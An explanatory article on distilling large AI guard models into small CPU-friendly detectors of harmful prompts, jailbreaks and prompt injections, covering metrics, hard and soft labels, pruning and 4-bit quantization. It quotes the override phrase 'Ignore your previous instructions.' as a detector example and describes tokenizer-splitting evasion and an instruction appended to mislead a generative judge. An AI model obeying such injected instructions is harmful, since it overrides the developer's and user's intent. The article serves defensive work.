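# Distilling Small Threat Detectors for CPUs and Ordinary GPUs Across Languages, Images and Audio

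## What small threat detectors do and how their accuracy is measured

A guard model is a classifier that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs for threats. Companies put guard models around large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots and AI agents) because a language model's own safety training does not stop every misuse. The strongest current open guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), and they need a graphics processor (GPU) to answer quickly. Many developers want a filter that runs on a laptop, a cheap server with only a central processor (CPU), or a single consumer graphics card with 8 to 16 GB of memory. So they train a small model to imitate a large one, a method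 called distillation, and often compress the small model further.

A guard can run before or after the language model. If it runs before, it sees only the prompt, but blocking a prompt at that point saves the compute needed to generate an answer. If it runs after, it sees both the prompt and the answer, and the extra context can help. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives a case in which the same guard model passes a prompt when it sees the prompt alone but flags it once the response is attached.

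### From text to verdict

Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* is a small detector with 86 million parameters. For the input "Ignore your previous instructions.", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list layer by layer based on the others, so "ignore" gets different values in "ignore your previous instructions" than in "ignore the noise". A final layer reduces these lists to two numbers, *b* for benign and *m* for malicious. The score is *e^m* / (*e^m* + *e^b*), which always falls between 0 and 1. If *m* were 3 and *b* were −2, the score would be 0.993.

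The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, usually 0.5, and count anything higher as an attack. Training determines the scores, but whoever runs the filter can change the threshold. Raising it blocks fewer harmless inputs but lets more attacks through.

Prompt Guard 2 takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises users to split longer text into segments and scan them in parallel, which gives a long document several chances to set off a false alarm. Attackers can disrupt tokenization by inserting odd spaces that break words into unfamiliar fragments, and Meta changed its tokenizer to resist that. Other detectors output several scores. The small models of da Cruz Filho and colleagues produce one for each of seven categories of harm, each with its own threshold, and an input is classified as safe when no score reaches its threshold.

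### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

"Threat" here can mean three things. A harmful request asks for help with something dangerous or illegal, such as spying on a stranger through a smart home camera. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to override what the developer or user asked for. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) reduces the last two to one question each: whether the input is an attempt to get past the safeguards to obtain unsafe content, and whether the text is meant to redirect the model from its original task.

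Neither of those questions is the same as "is this harmful?", and that is why two good detectors can return opposite verdicts on one prompt. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". A detector of harmful content has the reverse job. If both worked perfectly, they would still split like this:

| Input | Detector of harmful content | Detector of override attempts |
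|---|---|---|
| A plain request for ways to spy through a stranger's camera | Flag | Pass |
| The same request inside a role-play that tells the model to drop its rules | Flag | Flag |
| A request for a soup recipe inside the same role-play | Pass | Flag |
| "Ignore your previous instructions." | Pass | Flag |

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) independently tested 33 supervision systems. They disguised each of 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless, with jailbreak techniques such as scrambled encodings, invented scenarios and padding with innocent questions. They still labelled the disguised harmless requests as harmless. On their jailbreak tests, which added three other collections, every dedicated jailbreak detector wrongly flagged more than 25% of the harmless prompts on average. The commercial Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks and flagged 81.9% of the harmless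 prompts. Someone who would block any request disguised this way would call many of those flags correct, so the rates reflect disagreement about what a detector should block as well as weakness in the detectors.

The mismatch runs the other way too. Waibl and colleagues asked general-purpose language models whether prompts were harmful, and on two prompt-injection datasets the best of them caught 69.2%, while PIGuard, a small detector built for injections, caught 92.1% and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. (They add that a question about injection, rather than harm, might have narrowed the gap.)

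Even the meaning of "injection" varies. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.9% of the injections in its test, and Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's small detector of harmful content, caught 42.0%. The test includes attempts to extract confidential text and to mislead a model with false context, without any open command to disregard instructions. Some of Prompt Guard's misses may therefore be attacks that Meta did not design it to detect.

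Injections are also hard to detect because the same words can be innocent or hostile depending on where they appear. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) gives the example of "Delete all previous output", which is ordinary in a disk-utility manual and suspicious in a news article. A detector that receives only the retrieved text can't tell these cases apart. When Rai gave the first version of Prompt Guard such text, it caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless passages. Guards also miss injections in text they never receive. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which checks the user's latest message and the model's reply, explicitly excludes instructions in documents that never pass through it.

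### Encoders and generative guards

Small detectors come in two main designs. An encoder processes the whole input in one pass, with every token connected to every other, and outputs a score. A generative guard is a language model that generates its verdict token by token, such as the word "unsafe" followed by a category code. Each new token requires another pass through the network. The guard's score is the probability the model assigns to the verdict word.

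Many generative guards take the list of forbidden categories as part of their input, so a developer can change the policy by editing text, whereas an encoder's outputs are fixed at training. However, generative guards need more computation. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) classes many of the strongest open moderators as generative and identifies the resources needed to serve them as their main limitation. The computation grows sharply when the guard writes out its reasoning before answering. Na (2026) explains in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that a guard that writes *T* tokens of reasoning needs at least *T* + 1 passes, and that each pass takes more computation as the number of parameters rises. With 100 tokens of reasoning, a 1.24-billion-parameter guard does roughly 317 times the work of a 395-million-parameter encoder.

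The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers usually release guard models at 16 bits per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter guard needs 16 GB, which fills the largest ordinary graphics card before any input arrives. At 8 bits it needs 8 GB, and at 4 bits 4 GB. A 66-million-parameter encoder, the size of the widely used DistilBERT, needs 132 MB at 16 bits, 66 MB at 8 and 33 MB at 4. These figures cover only the stored parameters, and running the model takes some more memory. Storing numbers in fewer bits, known as quantization, allowed da Cruz Filho and colleagues to use the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on their 8 GB card. But going from 16 bits to 4 cuts memory by a factor of four, while going from 8 billion parameters to 66 million cuts it by a factor of 121, which is why developers train new, smaller models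 instead of just compressing the old ones.

### Counting the mistakes

Nearly every accuracy figure for a detector is calculated from four counts: attacks caught, attacks missed, harmless inputs flagged and harmless inputs passed. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues report that their DistilBERT student caught 4,442 of 5,761 harmful prompts and missed 1,319. It flagged 62 of 600 harmless prompts and passed 538.

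| Measure | What it is | DistilBERT's result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attacks caught | 4,442 / 5,761 = 77.1% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless inputs flagged | 62 / 600 = 10.3% |
| Precision | Share of flagged inputs that really are attacks | 4,442 / 4,504 = 98.6% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.865 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a detector that flags almost nothing gets a low F1 however precise it is. Flagging everything also gives a low F1 when attacks are scarce, but in this test set 90.6% of the prompts are harmful. Flagging every prompt would therefore give 100% recall, 90.6% precision and an F1 of 0.95, which is higher than DistilBERT's.

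When a detector sorts threats into categories, researchers often compute F1 for each category and take the plain average, the macro-F1, so rare categories count as much as common ones. In the same paper, Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.775 on physical harm and 0.384 on non-violent crime, and a macro-F1 of 0.556 over all seven categories. That is much lower than the results in the table, but choosing the right category out of seven is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Readers also have to check which classes a paper averaged over, since *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses the same term for the average over just two, harmless and harmful.

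All of these measures depend on the threshold, but the AUC (the area under the curve of recall plotted against FPR) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. A detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at a low FPR. For example, a detector that ranks 2% of harmless inputs above every attack and the other 98% below them all has an AUC of 0.98, but it catches nothing if the operator can tolerate flagging only 1% of harmless inputs.

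Recall at 1% FPR is therefore the most important measure for a filter in use. It is the share of attacks a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless inputs. A detector can have a high AUC and still do poorly on this measure. In Meta's own tests on a private English benchmark, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but caught 21.2% of attacks at 1% FPR, while the second version had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 97.5%. F1 can also mislead. Na's encoder and the 1.24-billion-parameter reasoning guard it was compared with had nearly equal average F1 (82.90 and 82.05 out of 100), but at 1% FPR the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and the reasoning guard 10.1%. Na attributes this to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so barely distinguish a certain attack from a merely suspicious prompt.

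### One attack in a thousand

Suppose a service handles a million requests, one in a thousand of them an attack, and its filter has 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks and also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. It therefore blocks 10,890 requests, about 8% of which are attacks.

The filter's F1 is 0.15 on the service's traffic because attacks are rare there. On a balanced test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same two error rates would give a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of 0.94. For half of the alarms on the service's traffic to be genuine, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.09%. DistilBERT's 98.6% precision in the table above came from a test set in which nine out of ten prompts were harmful. If one in a thousand were harmful, its precision would be under 1%.

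Shire and Kim ran this calculation on a detector they had trained, which had an F1 of 0.988. Its precision was 89.3% when one input in 10 was an attack, 43.1% when one in 100 was, and 7.0% when one in 1,000 was. The actual rate depends a lot on the service, and a popular target might see far more than one attack in 1,000 inputs. For web pages, the rate looks much lower. Rai cites a 2026 survey by Khodayari and colleagues that found injections on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about one in 100,000.

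False alarms also accumulate within a single job. If an AI agent calls 50 tools and a filter with a 1% FPR checks each output, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent.

The 1% also depends on which harmless inputs are used to measure it. Shire and Kim's detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of harmless prompts that touched on security or on how AI models behave. Engineers call it over-defense when a detector blocks harmless inputs because they resemble threats. Raising the threshold would not fix this, since about a third of the harmless prompts in their stress test scored 0.9 or higher.

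Published figures tend to overstate how well detectors perform with a threshold chosen in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless examples it tests on, and acknowledges that a deployed filter would need its threshold in advance. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets thresholds once on 200 curated prompts and once on real users' prompts, then reports the resulting false positive rate on new prompts. The evidence for a threshold can be thin with only 200 prompts, since 1% of them is two prompts.

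A single average can therefore stay the same while a filter becomes useless to the people it protects, and this can happen at any step of shrinking a guard model. How much recall at a low FPR is lost in training the small model, pruning it and quantizing it? In which languages does detection stop working, and can a small model cover images and audio at all? Does a detector trained on last year's attacks catch attacks written since then?

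## How a large guard model trains a small one

In distillation, a developer chooses a large guard model as the teacher, uses it to label a large body of text, trains a small model (the student) to reproduce those labels, and tests the student on data the teacher never labelled. The same steps work for detectors of harmful images and audio. The student can lose accuracy at any step, but errors in the teacher's labels are the hardest to notice, because a student that copies them perfectly appears to have trained well.

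### Choosing a teacher and labelling the text

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues, whose August 2026 study supplied the DistilBERT figures above, compared candidate guards on a benchmark and chose Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher because it had the highest macro-F1 (0.517) and the lowest false-positive rate (6.8%). The 1B version rarely used the categories for self-harm and sensitive information, so a student trained on its labels would have had few examples of either. The team left out models above 8 billion parameters because their graphics card couldn't run them efficiently, so the study doesn't show whether a stronger teacher would have produced better students.

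They then ran the teacher over about 97,000 English prompts from 19 public datasets and kept five more datasets for testing. At 3.4 prompts a second, this took 7.9 hours. The team converted each of Llama Guard's written verdicts into seven yes-or-no labels, one per category. The datasets had their own labels, but these followed different schemes, and the team used them only to audit the teacher.

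### Hard and soft labels

The student reduces each prompt to one number, *z*, which researchers call a logit, and turns it into a score *q* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). (In a detector with two output numbers, like Prompt Guard 2, *z* is *m* − *b*.) The label *t* is the score that the student should have given. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two:

*L* = −[*t* log *q* + (1 − *t*) log(1 − *q*)]

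A hard label sets *t* to 1 or 0, according to the teacher's verdict, while a soft label sets *t* to the teacher's probability, *p*. For both, the slope of the loss with respect to *z* is *q* − *t*, and each training step moves *z* in the opposite direction, in proportion to the slope.

Suppose the teacher scores a prompt at 0.7 and the student scores it at 0.4. The gradient is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 with the soft label and 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 with a hard label of 1. Both raise the student's score, but the hard label's gradient is twice as large and reaches zero only when the score is 1, while the soft label's reaches zero at 0.7.

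The choice between hard and soft labels matters most near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, hard labels round teacher scores of 0.51 and 0.99 to 1 and a score of 0.49 to 0. If the teacher narrowly misses an attack, scoring it 0.45, a hard label trains the student toward 0. Training on the soft label of 0.45 instead would let an operator with a lower threshold still catch the attack.

Papers often write the soft-label loss as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the soft cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy, which in this example is 0.795 − 0.611 = 0.184. The teacher's entropy doesn't depend on the student, so the two losses have the same gradient.

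Developers can also combine the teacher's soft label *p*, weighted 1 − λ, with a label *c* from the dataset, weighted λ. The gradient is then *q* − [(1 − λ)*p* + λ*c*], which is the same as training on a single label between the two. With λ at 0.5, a teacher at 0.7 and a dataset label of 1, that single label is 0.85, and the gradient for a student at 0.4 is −0.45.

The developer controls how soft the labels are by dividing the logits by a temperature, τ, before turning them into probabilities. A teacher's score of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of about 4.6. At τ = 4 that logit becomes 1.15 and the score 0.76, while a score of 0.7 becomes 0.55. High temperatures pull every label toward 0.5, and a temperature of 0 gives hard labels. In a task with thousands of possible answers, softening shows the student which wrong answers the teacher scored as nearly right. A yes-or-no verdict has only one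 wrong answer, so temperature only rescales the confidence. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that researchers used higher temperatures for image models and for early language students such as DistilBERT, but that most distillation of large language models now leaves τ at 1.

### Which kind of label works better

Two tests on guard models disagree about whether a student learns better from soft labels or hard ones. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) distilled Llama Guard 3 8B into a 435-million-parameter encoder and varied the temperature of the teacher's labels. The student did best at temperature 0, which makes the labels hard, so all the other experiments used hard labels. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) distilled an encoder of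 395 million parameters into one of 149 million. Over 400 training runs, the best mixture gave 0.6 of the weight to the teacher's soft labels and 0.4 to ordinary cross-entropy. More weight on the soft labels made training steadier, though going beyond 0.6 changed the results very little.

Lee and colleagues varied how soft the teacher's labels were, while Guo and colleagues varied how much weight the teacher's labels got relative to the training data's own. The teachers also differed. Soft labels help only if the teacher's confidence is informative. Guo's teacher was an encoder trained on the same datasets as its student, and its scores may be more informative than those of a generative guard, which can cluster near 0 and 1, as Na found for a reasoning guard. Soft labels should matter most for recall at a low FPR, but both studies report F1 or average-precision scores.

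For general language models, *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that a blend of hard and soft labels beats either alone. It also explains that many developers settle for hard labels because the strongest teachers are often closed, so outsiders see only their text, and because running a teacher throughout training costs too much.

A generative student has to copy more than one probability because it also writes a category or an explanation. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes distilling an 8-billion-parameter guard into one of 0.6 billion with two losses at once. Forward KL, the version above, trains the student to cover every answer the teacher might give, even unlikely ones. Reverse KL swaps teacher and student in the formula and trains the student to concentrate on the teacher's likeliest answers. For a single yes-or-no verdict, both losses reach zero when the student's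 score equals the teacher's, so the choice between them matters mainly for longer outputs.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a teacher helps. Their 149-million-parameter encoder reached an average F1 of 0.792 over ten benchmarks when they trained it directly, and 0.821 when they distilled it from the larger encoder, which scored 0.831. Distillation closed about three-quarters of the gap between the directly trained model and the larger encoder. Each figure comes from a search over many training runs, which inflates all three, but the directly trained model benefited from 600 runs and the distilled one from only 100.

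### Too few kinds of harmful request

Public collections of harmful requests are repetitive, and a small model trained on them tends to fit their phrasings and miss new ones. Lee and colleagues grouped their training prompts by similarity and found 65 clusters. To add variety, they had a language model write 100,000 more harmful requests. The teacher labelled each request alone, paired with a refusal, and paired with a harmful answer. The combined data formed 332 clusters.

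They measured the result by the area under the precision-recall curve. Like AUC, this metric needs no threshold, but its value depends on how common harmful inputs are in the test.

| Benchmark | Teacher (8B) | Student (435M) | Student with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.482 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
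| Average | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.836 |

The synthetic data helped a lot on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat and hardly at all on HarmBench. The score fell slightly on WildGuardMix, whose training portion supplied the original examples. We would expect this pattern if the student's original training data had lacked variety. But that doesn't explain everything, since the student beat its teacher on ToxicChat and on average even without the synthetic data. One likely reason is that half of its loss came from WildGuardMix's own labels, so it was not limited to copying Llama Guard.

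The gain in average F1 was much smaller, from 0.727 to 0.736. Crude edits to the existing prompts, such as swapping in synonyms and deleting words, raised the average area to 0.816, about half the gain from the synthetic data, but lowered F1. Additional synthetic requests helped less as the set grew from 20,000 to 100,000.

Student size also mattered. With the same synthetic data, a 71-million-parameter version of the encoder averaged 0.759 and a 184-million-parameter version 0.809. A generative student with 494 million parameters averaged only 0.706, below every encoder tested. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that their 395-million-parameter encoder beat a generative model with 2.8 billion parameters.

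### Six students of one teacher

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained six kinds of student on Llama Guard's hard labels. The simplest is a lexical baseline with no neural network, which weighs words, word pairs and short strings of characters. TextCNN and BiLSTM are neural networks of about 4 million parameters trained from scratch, while MiniLM and DistilBERT are encoders pretrained on general text. The largest student is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a generative model. The team trained it with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains 8.8 million added ones.

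The test has 6,361 prompts with labels from the benchmarks' creators rather than from the teacher. The harmful prompts include 1,176 that are plainly worded, 3,000 with adversarial phrasing, and 1,585 for development. The other 600 prompts are harmless. The team deleted any training prompt that also appeared in the test. The table gives macro-F1 over the seven harm categories and the share of harmless prompts flagged, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

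| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, plain prompts | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8B | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1B | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
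| DistilBERT | 66M | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
| MiniLM | 22M | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
| Lexical baseline | n/a | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |
| TextCNN | about 4M | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) |
| BiLSTM | about 4M | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) |

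On plain prompts, the lexical baseline scores higher than every neural student. Alarming words are enough to place many of those prompts in the right category. But these words don't reliably show whether a prompt is harmful, so the baseline also flags a quarter of the harmless prompts, many of which the team chose because they resemble violations.

The study's main claim for its students is that they raise fewer false alarms. The 0.5B student's 3.8% is clearly below the 1B guard's 11.5%, since the intervals don't come close to touching. But the conclusion presents the student as separate from both teachers, and its interval overlaps heavily with the 8B teacher's. The difference between them is 23 flagged prompts against 29, out of 600. The student also catches less, 70.8% of harmful prompts against the teacher's 73.6%, which is what a slightly higher threshold on the same detector would produce.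 The harmless test prompts come from some of the same datasets as the training data, too, which may favour the students over the teachers. (All these figures are for the uncompressed student, and its 8-bit version scored lower on plain prompts.)

The paper also claims that the students match the teachers on adversarial text. This holds for DistilBERT and MiniLM, and roughly for the 0.5B model, but TextCNN and BiLSTM are clearly worse. The adversarial prompts are all harmful, so a detector that flags prompts too readily is hardly penalized on them, and DistilBERT flags twice as many harmless prompts as its teacher. Because the study compares all models at a threshold of 0.5 rather than at an equal FPR, its results can't show whether a model detects threats better or just flags more prompts. The team still considers DistilBERT the most practical of the six because it answers in about 24 milliseconds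 on a desktop CPU.

The results apply only to harmful requests, because the team treated jailbreaks and prompt injections as a separate line of research and left them out.

### Why rebalancing mattered

The team then removed one component at a time from the training of TextCNN, the neural student that needs the least compute. Only removing the category weights from the loss made a large difference. About 68% of the training prompts are safe and only about 1,300 concern self-harm, so without the weights a network can reach a low loss by nearly always answering "safe". The team therefore multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, capped at 12. The weight for self-harm is roughly 8.

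Without the weights, macro-F1 on plain prompts fell from 0.422 to 0.251. Recall on harmful prompts fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and F1 on self-harm from 0.573 to 0.196. The share of harmless prompts flagged also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, because the network flagged fewer prompts of both kinds.

Part of this effect is equivalent to lowering the threshold. If a prompt has a true probability *p* of belonging to a category, a weight of *w* moves the score that minimises the loss from *p* to *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). With *w* = 8, the score passes 0.5 once *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. A network trained without weights might have recovered much of its lost recall with a lower threshold, but the study doesn't test that. The team kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout because their development data had no harmless prompts, so tuning on it would have lowered thresholds without measuring false alarms. The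 *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar effect, in which doubling the share of safe examples made the guard pass borderline prompts it had previously flagged.

The other changes were too small to interpret. Adding 22,000 prompts whose licences forbid commercial use raised macro-F1 by 0.005 and the FPR by 2.7 percentage points. Removing the team's corrections to the teacher's labels raised macro-F1 by 0.021. Each result comes from a single training run, and TextCNN's score differs by 0.029 between the ablation and the main comparison (0.422 and 0.451). The first result does suggest that a company can leave out the restricted data with little loss in performance.

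### What the students inherit

Random errors in the teacher's labels largely cancel out over thousands of examples, but if the teacher consistently labels one kind of harmful prompt as safe, the student learns to do the same.

The students' per-category scores follow the same pattern as their teacher's. On hate and defamation, Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 0.513 and the 1B version 0.634. DistilBERT, MiniLM and the 0.5B model, all trained on the 8B version's labels, score between 0.463 and 0.482. On physical harm, the 8B guard does better than the 1B, at 0.775 against 0.610, and these students score between 0.668 and 0.703. The students also inherited the teacher's tendency to assign only one category to each prompt. Llama Guard assigned two categories in only 13 of 25,997 unsafe labels, and the 0.5B student never did so on the test.

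Da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected two kinds of teacher error by hand. The teacher often missed personal information, so they added that label to 1,711 synthetic records that had been generated to contain it. The teacher also passed some prompts from two collections that contain only harmful ones. They relabeled these prompts with the 1B guard's label if it flagged them and otherwise with the dataset's own label, and dropped the 90 that neither resolved. The corrections affected under 3% of the training data and made no measurable difference to the scores. This method also requires already knowing the right label, and the teacher's worst errors are likely to be on examples where nobody does.

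Shared errors can also mislead researchers. Every model did badly on harmful advice, with F1 between 0.29 and 0.42 on plain prompts for the teachers and the three strongest neural students. Because models of such different sizes failed alike, the team concluded that the category was badly defined and proposed a narrower definition. They may be right, but the students learned the category from one teacher, and the other guard is a smaller model from the same family, so they would fail alike even if the definition were sound. The team's category is also broader than Llama Guard's, which has no code for the extra part, so the students could hardly have learned that part from the labels.

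Independent test labels reveal these problems but don't fix them. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks and the teacher misses 200. A student that copies the teacher exactly has 100% recall when scored against the teacher's labels, but 80% against the true labels. A student that caught some of the 200 missed attacks would score worse against the teacher's labels, because those detections would count as false alarms.

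### Several teachers instead of one

A second teacher can catch errors that the first makes consistently, provided the two don't make the same ones. The Qwen team had several versions of its language models label training data for Qwen3Guard and combined their votes, using a small set of human labels as a reference. The combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against human annotators. *SafeDream* (2026), on detecting jailbreaks early in a conversation, turns votes into soft labels, so a turn flagged by two of three classifiers gets a label of 2/3. This label reflects disagreement between models instead of one model's confidence.

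The Qwen team then cleaned the labels further. They split the data in half, trained models on one half with a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and used them to correct the labels of the other half. For the 4-billion-parameter guard, this raised average F1 on prompts by 0.47 points when borderline cases counted as unsafe and by 1.10 when they counted as safe. The 0.47-point gain comes entirely from one benchmark, ToxicChat, because the changes on the other six cancel out. This cross-checking removes inconsistent labels but can't remove an error that appears in both halves.

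Rai used two models from different families to label the training data. A 35-billion-parameter teacher wrote and labelled 5,233 pairs of a user's question and a retrieved text, and a 120-billion-parameter judge relabelled them without seeing the teacher's answers. The two models agreed on 95.0% of the pairs, and Rai trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student only on pairs where they agreed. Training raised the student's recall from 11.6% to 99.4%, and the trained student flagged 2.6% of harmless texts.

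However, Rai also kept only agreed pairs in the test set, which made the test easier. The original test included 120 matched cases in which the same sentence is harmless in one document and an attack in another, and filtering out the judge's disagreements broke up about half of them. On the full 120, the student got both versions right 75.0% of the time. Two teachers also can't supply examples that neither includes. The student caught two of 300 passages from an external set that carried false facts instead of instructions, though Rai considers such passages outside the detector's scope.

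Generative teachers can also be misled when they label injections, because the text they are judging may contain instructions addressed to them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this by appending an instruction aimed at the judge. A 7-billion-parameter language model acting as a detector then missed 31 attacks that it had caught before, while none of the encoders missed an attack for that reason. If two generative teachers both followed such an instruction, they would agree on the wrong label, and a filter based on agreement would pass it on to the student.

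## What pruning and quantization cost in accuracy

Developers can shrink a guard model by pruning it, which removes layers, neurons or vocabulary entries, and by quantizing it, which stores each remaining number in fewer bits. Meta used both techniques to shrink Llama Guard 3 1B from 2.8 GB to 0.4 GB, and described the process in November 2024. The compressed version is called Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4.

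The table shows how the model's size changes with pruning and quantization. Despite its name, Llama Guard 3 1B has about 1.5 billion parameters. A gigabyte here is 1,024³ bytes.

| Version | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,498 million | 16 | 2.8 GB |
| After removing 4 of 16 layers and some neurons | 1,123 million | 16 | 2.1 GB |
| After rounding to 4 bits | 1,123 million | 4 | 0.5 GB |
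| After cutting the output layer to 20 tokens | 860 million | 4 | 0.4 GB |

Meta also trained the compressed model to imitate a teacher, to win back some of the accuracy it had lost.

### Choosing which layers and neurons to remove

Meta ran sample texts through the guard to find the parts that contributed least. For each token, a layer receives a list of numbers, *x*, and passes on an adjusted list, *y*. The layer's score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, averaged over all the tokens in the sample:

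cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

If the input *x* is (3, 4), a layer that outputs (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, and a layer that outputs (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. A layer whose output closely resembles its input changes little, so it can be removed. Meta's written description reverses this rule, which must be a mistake, because following it would remove the layers that change their input the most.

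Each layer also contains a block of neurons, which expands the list of 2,048 numbers to 8,192 values and then shrinks it back. A neuron's score measures how strongly it activates on the sample. In its simplest form, the score of neuron *j* is the average size of its activation *h* over *N* tokens:

score(*j*) = (1/*N*) × Σ |*h_j*|

A neuron that stays near zero on almost every text adds little to the result, so Meta kept only the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons in each remaining layer. Removing each neuron cut 6,144 parameters, for a total of about 11 million per layer.

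Both scores depend on the sample. A neuron that responds only to a rare kind of attack looks idle if the sample contains few such attacks, and the average F1 after pruning might not show the lost accuracy on them.

After removing parts of a model, developers retrain it so that the remaining layers can adapt to their changed inputs, a step often called healing. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared the cosine score with a newer method on a general 8-billion-parameter language model. After healing, the two did about equally well with 25% of the model removed, but the newer method was consistently better at 50%. This suggests that healing matters more than the choice of score when the cut is modest. Meta removed a quarter of the layers, so a better score probably wouldn't have helped much.

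### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, from −8 to 7. To fit the model's weights into that range, Meta divided them into groups and gave each group a scale, *s*, based on its largest weight. The model stores a whole number *k* for each weight *w* and multiplies it by the scale to get an approximate weight, *ŵ*:

*s* = max|*w*| / 7.5

*k* = round(*w* / *s*), limited to the range −8 to 7

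*ŵ* = *s* × *k*

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.60. The scale is 0.60/7.5 = 0.08. Dividing a weight of 0.25 by the scale gives 3.125, which the model stores as 3 and reads back as 0.24. The largest weight becomes 7.5, which would round to 8, but the limit is 7, so it reads back as 0.56. No weight in the group changes by more than 0.04, half the scale.

One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 2.4, the scale would be 0.32 and the weight of 0.25 would round to 0.32. Smaller groups limit this effect, but each group needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale adds an eighth of a bit per weight in groups of 128 and half a bit in groups of 32.

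Eight bits give 256 levels instead of 16, so the first group's scale would be about 0.0047 and the weight of 0.25 would read back as 0.2494. The rounding error is so much smaller that 8-bit versions usually behave almost exactly like the original.

Many developers round the weights of a finished model, which is quick. Meta instead used quantization-aware training, which puts the rounding inside the training loop. At each step the model computes its answer with rounded weights, while training adjusts a full-precision copy of them. A small change to a full-precision weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is zero almost everywhere, and training would stall. The standard workaround is to calculate the adjustments as if rounding had a slope of 1. In the example above, the stored number stays at 3 until training pushes the full-precision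 weight past 0.28, then jumps to 4. Training continues until the model works well with the rounded weights.

Meta stored the embedding table in 4 bits too. This table maps each of about 128,000 tokens to 2,048 numbers and holds 31% of the final model's parameters. Developers can also shorten the table, but this affects which languages a guard can process.

### Cutting the output layer to 20 tokens

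A language model generates each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary, which takes another table as large as the embeddings. Llama Guard outputs only "safe", "unsafe" and category codes, which need 20 tokens, so Meta deleted the rest of the table and saved about 131 MB at 4-bit precision.

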